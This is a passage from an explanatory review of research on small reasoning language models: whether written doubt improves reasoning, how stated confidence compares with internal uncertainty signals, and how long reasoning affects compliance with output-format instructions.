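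For example, suppose a model starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and the target is 0.5. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of useful doubt, and useful doubt removes 0.3 bits each time, the bound is 1.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) = 50 steps. The formula is sound, but it assumes that doubt is useful often enough, which is the point in dispute. It also covers only the model's uncertainty, and a model can become certain of a wrong answer.

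The argument also doesn't establish that a model has to write its internal assessment down as doubt to use it. A language model's later computations can draw on the activations from earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves, so an unwritten assessment could still influence what comes next. Writing it down may make it easier to use.

The strongest evidence comes from training experiments. Kim and colleagues started with 800 traces that contained "wait" an average of 77 times. They had a model rewrite the traces as direct solutions without the doubt, then trained several models on either the original or the rewritten traces. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME 2024 problems each model solved in a single attempt.

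| Model | Before training | Original traces | Rewritten by a teacher | Rewritten by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The gap for the 14-billion-parameter model, 18 problems compared with 4 or fewer, is too large to be luck. The results for the two smaller models conflict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved nothing after training on the doubtful traces and did better with the direct solutions. Kim and colleagues think the model couldn't learn the doubtful style because words like "wait" had been extremely improbable for it before training.

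The rewriting removed more than doubt, because the teacher model was also told to leave out any wandering or trial and error. The original traces showed models trying an approach, finding a problem and switching, and the rewritten ones did not. The experiment therefore shows that training on the messier traces can help a great deal, but not whether the expressions of doubt caused the improvement.

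Timing also seems to matter. When Kim and colleagues inserted "Wait" just before Qwen3-14B-Base gave its final answer, the model rarely benefited. In one example, they added that 17 was not the answer, and the model redid the problem and gave 17 again. Putting two worked examples full of doubt in the prompt improved its results substantially. Their explanation is that doubt has to shape the reasoning while it is still under way. In the informal GSM8K experiment, however, late insertions often worked best, but the problems were much easier and the models already tended to recheck their work.

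This account is more compatible with the findings of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro than it seems, because Kim and colleagues treat doubt as information and correction as a separate action that may or may not follow. On this view, a "wait" still expresses uncertainty even if the model doesn't change course, and a low success rate for changes of strategy doesn't show that the uncertainty was useless. But this also makes the theory harder to test, because it is consistent with a trace whether or not doubt leads to a correction.

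### Inside a model just before "wait"

If written doubt reflects an internal assessment, the activations should show signs of it before the word expressing doubt appears. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for such signs in the 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation built on Llama. They used a crosscoder, which breaks the activations of two related models, here the distillation and its base model, into a shared list of 32,768 features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that tends to become active in particular kinds of text.

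For each feature, the researchers estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if they set that feature to zero just before the word. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Many of the features that raised it were active when the model was backtracking. Those that lowered it were more varied, and included features active when the model was finishing a solution or starting again.

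They then strengthened or weakened each of the 100 features while the model worked on a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its first approach, concluded, brought up irrelevant memories or repeatedly wrote "I don't know". Strengthening many of the features that promote "wait" just produced strings of the word, so those features may control only the word itself.

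Troitskii and colleagues strengthened one feature at a time over the first 100 tokens on 100 MATH-500 problems, of which the model normally got 81 right. Three features that suppress "wait" left accuracy between 79% and 84%, and one that promotes it reduced accuracy to 61%. All four made responses 21% to 45% longer. The internal features that influence the word "wait" can therefore also change the reasoning that follows. The experiment didn't test whether those features become more active when the model has made a mistake, as they would have to if they reflected the model's assessment of its own progress.

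## Does the confidence a model states match its internal uncertainty?

A model's stated confidence usually doesn't match its internal uncertainty closely. Reasoning models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, especially on hard factual questions. A simple classifier can often get a more realistic confidence estimate from the same model's internal activations, and researchers have trained a 14-billion-parameter model to state that estimate. But the internal signal mostly reflects how hard a question is for the model, and doesn't reveal errors the model makes consistently.

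### Three places to look for uncertainty

The confidence a model states is the easiest sign of its uncertainty to observe. The model generates this number or phrase one token at a time, like the rest of its text, so the stated confidence need not match anything measurable inside the model.

Next-token probabilities are another source of evidence about a model's internal uncertainty. If a model gives "69" a probability of 95% when it answers the pens question, and "59" a probability of 2%, software can record both figures. It can also compute the entropy at every token and track it through the trace. But these probabilities describe the choice of the next token, so a model may divide the probability between "so" and "therefore" even when it would give one number a high probability.

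Researchers can also look at the hidden activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. They train a probe on the activations from many graded answers. If $h$ is the list at a chosen token, a typical probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right. (Other probes read which answer the model currently favours.) This method needs access to the model's weights.

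A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher on average. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-following models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones better than the stated percentage does.

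Reasoning might narrow the gap between a model's stated confidence and its internal uncertainty, because a model that has just written out its doubts could take them into account when it gives a confidence score.

### Better calibration at 32 billion parameters

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six datasets, all at 32 billion parameters. Each model chose one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and each phrase stood for a range of probabilities. Besides AUROC and ECE, the researchers used the Brier score,

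$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on both AUROC and the Brier score.

On TriviaQA, the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although the two were about equally accurate. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used one of the two highest confidence phrases for more than 80% of the questions. The distilled model's stated confidence varied more but was still rarely below 55%.

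The count of 33 is less reliable because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical scores to three decimal places on all six datasets, so one set is probably a copying error. In a separate run that used phrases without probabilities, Qwen3's scores differed from QwQ's and still favoured reasoning, with an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.079 for reasoning and 0.169 for non-reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues also cut each trace at every tenth of its length and made the model give an answer and a confidence level at that point. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the trace got longer. Ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and some got worse. They then edited the R1 distillation's traces to see which parts mattered.

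| Trace available to the model (TriviaQA) | ECE | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |

Accuracy stayed between 70% and 73% in all four cases, so the changes come from the confidence. The most harmful edit removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the parts of the trace that supported the final answer. If the model bases its confidence on the trace, the edited trace would give it little basis for lowering that confidence.

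Removing expressions of doubt from the model's reasoning made the model overconfident, but its stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were generally right. The expressions of doubt had lowered its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but had not helped identify which answers were wrong.

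Making the models think longer by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration further. The advantage of reasoning models grew with model size, so these results probably overstate the benefit for a model with 8 or 14 billion parameters.

### Worse calibration on hard factual questions

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes models of 14 billion parameters and reports less encouraging results. It compares ordinary Qwen2.5 models with R1 distillations, which DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, and with versions that other developers trained further by reinforcement learning. The models stated their confidence as a percentage. The table gives the ECE and, in the last column, the number of questions each model declined to answer in the two factual tests, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

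| Model | AIME | GPQA | SimpleQA | FreshQA | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, ordinary | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.625 | 0.436 | 1,136 |
| 14B, distilled | 0.342 | 0.244 | 0.719 | 0.523 | 102 |
| 14B, distilled, then reinforcement learning | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.705 | 0.514 | 103 |
| 32B, ordinary | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 | 2,492 |
| 32B, distilled | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 | 76 |
| 32B, distilled, then reinforcement learning | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 | 63 |

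Distillation greatly improved calibration on mathematics and science but made it worse on factual questions. Reinforcement learning undid most of that damage at 32 billion parameters and little of it at 14 billion.

The models' calibration improved on mathematics, but their stated confidence may have fallen only slightly. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model stated an average confidence of about 87% on AIME and got 11% right, while the distilled one stated about 81% and got 47% right. Most of the improvement therefore came from the 36-point rise in accuracy, since confidence fell by only about 6 points.

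A long trace doesn't help in the same way on factual questions, because it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The distilled models nonetheless almost never output "I don't know". When the 14-billion-parameter distilled model answered questions that the ordinary one had declined, it was right 2.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.718. It was also worse calibrated on the questions that both models answered (an ECE of 0.692, compared with 0.598), so the extra questions can't explain the whole difference.

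Both papers tested the same pair of 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Instruct and the R1 distillation, yet reached opposite conclusions about factual questions. One likely reason is that the second paper used a harder test. The two models got more than 70% of TriviaQA right in the first paper, but only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA in the second. The way a model is asked to state its confidence also matters. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare number instead of one of ten phrases, the distilled model's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.184, hardly better than the ordinary model's 0.195. On their other factual dataset it was slightly worse, at 0.380 compared with 0.374. The distilled model's numbers still ranked its answers better on both datasets, so they remained useful for finding errors even though they were no longer clearly better calibrated.

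### A better estimate inside the model

A model may state too much confidence because it has no better estimate to give. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested this with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained a probe on activations at the last token before the answer, using graded answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence on new TriviaQA questions and three other sets of factual questions, sampling ten traces per question.

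| Test | Qwen3-14B's accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Ministral showed the same pattern, with an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.247 for stated confidence and 0.023 for the probe. In one example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture, when the correct answer was Glasgow. It wrote in its trace that it wasn't fully sure, but stated a confidence of 85%. The probe's estimate was 66%, which is still too high for a wrong answer but closer to the doubt expressed in the trace.

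The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on graded answers, unlike the model's stated confidence. Xi and colleagues therefore also used graded TriviaQA answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a better-calibrated figure. If the stated confidence were only badly scaled, the curve should have worked on other tests too.

They then tried to get the model to state the probe's estimate. They sampled 20 traces for each training question, scored them with the probe, and replaced every mention of the stated confidence with that score. They used a larger model to reject traces whose wording clashed with the new number, then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited traces. The table gives the ECE of each approach on TriviaQA and averaged over the other three tests.

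| Source of the confidence figure | TriviaQA | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Stated confidence, converted by a fitted curve | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.251 | 0.695 |
| Retrained, with the original numbers left in place | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Retrained to state the share of its samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
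| Retrained to state the probe's score | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Retraining on the original numbers changed little, so the improvement came from the probe's scores. The fitted conversion curve worked on TriviaQA but much less well elsewhere. The retrained model also ranked its answers better, and its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.825 to 0.928. A conversion curve could not have improved the ranking, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

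The original model's activations therefore contained usable information about its chances of being right that its stated confidence did not convey. The retrained model states reasonable estimates without a probe, so a model of this size is capable of doing so. The experiment doesn't show that the original model used or withheld the information in its activations, because a probe can find patterns that help predict its labels but have no effect on the model's output.

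Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would submit its answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This held in both ordinary and reasoning models. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced the components that produce the stated number and found that they responded to the answer the model had settled on, largely regardless of whether it was correct. But stated confidence does carry some information about correctness, as Qwen3-14B's AUROC of 0.825 shows. The signal was weaker in Qwen3-4B, where Pandey and colleagues found values of 0.633 to 0.667 on other benchmarks.

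Answer-token probabilities also come from inside the model, but they do poorly, probably because the model usually states its answer in the trace before formally giving it. The model is then nearly certain to copy that answer, whether or not it is right.

Signals visible to a reader didn't transfer well either. Xi and colleagues trained a classifier on trace length, the number of hesitations, stated confidence and token probability. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.858, a little better than stated confidence alone. On the other three tests it averaged 0.697, slightly worse than stated confidence alone at 0.715.

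The probe is worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral. Its much higher overall scores come mainly from distinguishing questions the model can answer from those it can't, much as trace length partly measures difficulty. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer.

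Qwen3-14B sometimes gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options. On average, the probe estimated a 67% chance that these answers were correct. Neither the probe nor the retrained model could detect such confident misconceptions. On MATH-500, the probe still tended to give correct answers higher estimates than wrong ones, but its percentages no longer matched how often the answers were correct.

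### Uncertainty over the course of a trace

Token probabilities are more informative along the way than at the final answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, followed three quantities through the traces of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One was the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Another was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when $p$ is one half. The third,

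$$\left\| \nabla_\theta\, p \right\|^2,$$

measures how much that probability would shift if the model's weights $\theta$ changed slightly. A high value suggests that training did little to settle the matter.

They computed each quantity both for the next token and for the answer the model eventually gave, producing six curves per trace. They described each curve by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A classifier then used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. For comparison, they also tested Self-Certainty, a simpler score that measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. The table gives the AUROC on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

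| Model | 30 features, GSM8K | Self-Certainty, GSM8K | 30 features, ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 |

The best GSM8K result, 0.807, comes from a model without dedicated reasoning training. For Qwen3-0.6B, the more elaborate method did no better than Self-Certainty. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored close to chance on ProntoQA, so we can infer little about one kind of problem from the shape of uncertainty on another.

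Uncertainty was generally higher throughout wrong traces and fell less as they went on. Kim and colleagues had found that entropy fell in much the same way in right and wrong solutions by two larger Qwen models. The two findings are compatible because the average curves for right and wrong traces overlap a good deal here too, and the classifier combines many small differences.

In one contrary result, the final answers in wrong traces looked better supported by training, on the gradient measure, than those in right traces. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can take poorly supported steps towards an answer that is wrong but familiar. This reading is tentative because the measure is an approximation, but it would help explain why models can sound sure of wrong answers.

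The researchers could also predict errors from the first 300 tokens, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. That may not be very early in a trace, because Su and colleagues found that even the R1 distillation averaged only 667 tokens for its right answers on this benchmark, and ordinary models usually write less. The researchers also excluded traces that never reached an answer, about 10% of those from the two reasoning models.

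### Early commitment and lasting doubt

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways errors may develop, committed failure and persistent uncertainty. In a committed failure, a model might misread the pens question as saying that the school gives away 15 boxes, and then calculate without hesitation. Any sign of trouble would come near the beginning. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, and signs of trouble keep building until the end.

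To look for these patterns, they computed entropy and four related measures over the first $T$ tokens of each trace, with $T$ ranging from 128 to 2,048. They trained a classifier to detect errors from each opening section and another from the whole trace. They scored the classifiers by PR-AUC, which reflects both how many flagged answers are really wrong and how many wrong answers get flagged. The key quantity is

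$$\Delta(T) = \text{PR-AUC}(\text{first } T \text{ tokens}) - \text{PR-AUC}(\text{whole trace})$$

If $\Delta$ is positive for some $T$, reading more of the trace makes errors harder to detect, and the researchers take this as a sign of commitment. If errors are always easiest to detect from the whole trace, the researchers call the pattern persistent uncertainty.

Of 23 combinations of model and test, 14 showed commitment and 9 showed persistent uncertainty. Qwen3.5-2B showed commitment on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, but persistent uncertainty on coding. Llama-3.1-8B showed commitment on GSM8K but persistent uncertainty on MATH-500. Qwen3.5-9B showed persistent uncertainty on GPQA, the only test on which its results were usable.

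The distinction makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. The pooled value of $\Delta$ was only 0.013, and in every small model that showed commitment, the difference could be due to chance. All 14 committed combinations had a positive $\Delta$, but a positive $\Delta$ was the criterion for calling them committed. The labels also describe a model's errors on a whole test, so a reader can't use them to identify which kind of failure a particular trace contains.

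Self-consistency, which samples many answers and checks how often they agree, can be misleading if a model commits early to the same mistake in each sample, because the wrong answers will agree. On GPQA, agreement among 15 samples still detected errors much better than uncertainty in a single trace, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 compared with 0.42. Combining the two raised Qwen3.5-9B's PR-AUC by a further 0.035, which could be due to chance.

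### Predicting the outcome after four tokens

Probes seem to detect signs of failure even earlier. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as the models worked on 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of the trace, a probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. A combination of entropy and length reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

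Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, so the probe must be using information about the question. Its AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score based only on a problem's group would reach an AUROC of 0.77 over the full set. The probe provides some information beyond the group label, but much of its apparent ability to predict success comes from estimating difficulty.

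David also stopped every response at 512 tokens, which is very short for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning on. The Qwen Team reports that this model gets 97.4% of MATH-500 right when it has enough tokens to finish, so many of its failures on hard problems were probably unfinished traces. The probe may therefore have been predicting which problems need a long answer.

David warns about a different distortion, which can affect any comparison of early and late signals that doesn't follow the same set of traces throughout. The number of traces in the analysis fell from 1,500 at four tokens to 566 at 512 tokens because the shorter ones had ended, and those that remained were mostly attempts at hard problems. The probe's performance seemed to decline later in the trace, but it stayed nearly constant within each difficulty group.

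### Confidence that follows the wording

If stated confidence reflects the activations only loosely, it may depend on features of the text. The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues is direct evidence of this, since removing phrases such as "I think" raised the R1 distillation's stated confidence without changing its accuracy. They noticed another cue in ordinary models, which tended to state 95% confidence on multiple-choice questions when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when they had to pick the nearest one.

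Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for such cues in six reasoning models and three ordinary ones. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option after the trace, rather than as a number the model stated. They then counted phrases of one to five words in each trace and fitted a regression to predict confidence from the counts.

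In a Qwen-based R1 distillation, "maybe", "perhaps" and phrases containing "hmm" were associated with higher confidence in the chosen option, while "double check" and "make sure" were associated with lower confidence. The phrases most strongly linked to confidence had almost no link to accuracy. The higher confidence that accompanies "maybe" doesn't contradict the editing experiment, because a trace full of "maybe" can still end by naming one option, which then gets a high probability, even though the same words would lead the model to state a lower confidence.

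To test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to it in one run and to use them in another.

| Model | ECE, normal | ECE, avoiding the phrases | ECE, using the phrases | Accuracy, normal → avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation (Qwen) | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7% → 63.0% |
| R1 distillation (Llama) | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 62.0% → 25.1% |
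| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% → 82.6% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% → 55.3% |

The paper concludes that suppressing the phrases improves calibration without hurting performance, but only the Nemotron results clearly support this. In Qwen3 and the Qwen-based distillation, instructions to use the phrases helped as much as instructions to avoid them, so any added instruction about wording might have had the same effect. The Llama-based distillation became much better calibrated but lost more than half its accuracy. The correlations between wording and confidence are therefore more convincing than the claim that particular phrases cause overconfidence.

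Hedges might still be informative if each model used them consistently in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses and counting how many did not contradict it. They then defined the meaning of a hedge as the average internal confidence of the sentences where the model uses it.

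They used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For Qwen3-0.6B, the predictions were off by 14 points on average within the same dataset and by 26 points on a different one. For Qwen3-8B, the errors were 10 and 15 points. The averages for different hedges were also similar, so knowing whether a model wrote "perhaps" or "likely" gave little information about how consistent its answers were.

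Many wrong answers contain no hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models with at least 27 billion parameters on 142 factual questions, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The models hedged more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong final answers compared with 11.1% of right ones, but 40% of the unhedged answers were still wrong.

The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but they hedged their wrong guesses about as often as their wrong answers to the complete questions (27.3% compared with 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

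## Does long reasoning make small models break the required output format?

Reasoning makes small models break some format requirements more often and others less often, and the net change is usually a few percentage points. Traces that never reach an answer are a bigger problem, and in some tests they account for most of the errors. Researchers have not directly tested whether doubt in a trace predicts that a finished answer will have the wrong format.

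### How a program checks the form of an answer

Suppose a prompt asks for the answer to the pens question in lower-case letters, without commas, and ending with the exact phrase "any other questions?" A short program can check these requirements without checking whether 69 is the right number. It deletes the trace, searches the remaining text for capitals and commas, and compares the last words with the required phrase.

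If a prompt sets $n$ constraints, and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer meets constraint $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, researchers usually compute two scores:

$$\text{hard} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i \qquad\qquad \text{soft} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

An answer that meets two constraints out of three gets a hard score of 0 and a soft score of 0.67.

A long trace can cause format failures by putting thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer, which may weaken the instruction's influence. It can also lead the model to add unrequested explanations, which may break a word limit or contain a forbidden comma. If the trace and the answer share a limit on output length, the trace can leave no room for the answer.

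### Constraints on mathematics problems

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu, Gu and colleagues added one to three constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school questions to AIME. They tested 23 models and graded mathematical correctness separately from compliance with the constraints. Only Qwen3-14B met every constraint on more than half of the problems. The table gives percentages for some of the small models.

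| Model | Met all constraints | Right answer, no constraints set | Right answer, constraints set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9 | 41.0 | 32.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 52.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.0 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.4 | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.9 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1 | 59.8 | 36.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3 | 67.1 | 51.0 |
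| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |

The R1 distillations broke more constraints than Qwen3 models of similar size, and their mathematics also suffered more when the prompt set constraints.

Fu and colleagues then sorted the responses of Qwen3-0.6B, the Llama-based R1 distillation and Qwen3-32B into six groups by trace length. In all three models, compliance fell as traces got longer. Problem difficulty could explain much of this, since harder problems produce longer traces and Qwen3-8B met all the constraints on 56.7% of the GSM8K problems but only 20.0% of the harder AIME problems.

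Two experiments changed trace length directly. In one, software added "Wait" whenever the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation was about to end its trace on a GSM8K problem. The soft score fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. The problems stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the fall.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained the same model further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward, so a low limit taught the model to be brief.

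| Length limit in training (tokens) | Met all constraints | Soft score | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

The paper says compliance falls consistently as the token limit rises, but the hard score rises slightly between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The highest and lowest hard scores differ by only 20 problems out of 420. The soft score falls at every step, so the table gives modest support to the idea that longer reasoning weakens compliance.

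Fu and colleagues suspected that models missed constraints because the instruction was too far from the answer. To test this, they added "Wait" at the end of the trace and repeated the constraint. The 1.5-billion-parameter distillation then met all the constraints on 21.7% of problems, up from 17.1%, and Qwen3-32B on 59.3%, up from 43.8%. Compliance improved even though the traces became slightly longer, so length alone can't be what hurts it. The reminder also lowered the smaller model's mathematical accuracy from 31.7% to 22.4%.

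Some of the decline in following constraints comes from training, not from the length of any one trace. Qwen2.5-7B met all the constraints on 16.0% of problems before reasoning training and on 7.9% after imitating long traces from the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the figure to 10.5%, or to 14.5% when the reward included a small bonus for using the markers around the thinking block.

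### The same model with and without a trace

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights for both runs. IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a program can check. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the answer met every constraint, and how many prompts changed from fail to pass or from pass to fail when reasoning was switched on.

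| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Reasoning corrected nearly as many answers as it made wrong. Results were slightly better for Hunyuan, a family of models from the Chinese company Tencent. Reasoning raised the scores of the 1.8- and 4-billion-parameter models by 1.7 and 3.3 points and left the 7-billion-parameter model's score unchanged.

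Whether reasoning helped depended more on the type of constraint than on the model. Senthil Kumar found that reasoning made Qwen3 better at five types that involve counting or coordinating the whole answer, and worse at nine that depend on exact local form, where one stray character means failure. Senthil Kumar grouped the types using Qwen3's results, so the pattern in Qwen3 is partly built in. Hunyuan provides an independent test, and its three small models showed the same split, with compliance rising by 11 to 20 points on the first group and falling by 5 to 10 points on the second.

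Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, reached a similar conclusion by reading the outputs. They compared plain prompts with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, mostly in ordinary instruction-following models. Nearly all the models did worse on IFEval when they reasoned. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or wrapping the whole answer in quotation marks, and with unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or added helpful but forbidden text, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language or a comment after a required closing phrase.

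Adding text the prompt didn't ask for seems to explain much of the drop in format compliance. With reasoning on, Qwen3-1.7B's final answers were 67 words longer on average, and Qwen3-8B's were 14 words longer. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning lowered compliance with exact-form constraints by 8.5 points. When Senthil Kumar compared only answer pairs of similar length, the drop shrank to around 2 points. But this comparison leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the answer most, so it may understate the remaining effect.

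The evidence that models lose track of the instruction during long reasoning is weaker. When a language model computes its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. Li and colleagues measured the average attention that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to the words of the constraint while writing its answer, and found that it was usually lower after a trace. Some drop is inevitable because the weights add up to 1 and a trace adds more tokens to share them. But the drop was larger where reasoning had made compliance worse, especially in the model's early and middle layers. Senthil Kumar found that the part of a trace most relevant to the constraint came in the first third about half the time, often well before the model began its answer.

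Neither study found trace length useful for predicting when a model would fail to follow instructions. In the R1 distillations with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found correlations of −0.18 and −0.16 between trace length and the benefit of reasoning on IFEval. The correlations were close to zero on ComplexBench, which tests more complicated combinations of instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, longer reasoning went with slightly better compliance on both tests. Senthil Kumar also found weak correlations, some positive and some negative. The stronger pattern in Fu and colleagues' data may reflect the difficulty of their mathematics problems, since most IFEval prompts contain no hard problem to solve.

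### Getting compliance back

Li and colleagues tried four remedies: showing the model corrected examples, asking it to review and revise its answer, letting it choose whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that choice. The table gives the percentage of constraints met on IFEval.

| Model | No reasoning prompt | Reasoning prompt | Examples | Review | Model chooses | Classifier chooses |
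|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16.8 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 17.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.9 | 25.1 | 30.1 | 36.4 | 26.2 | 30.1 |

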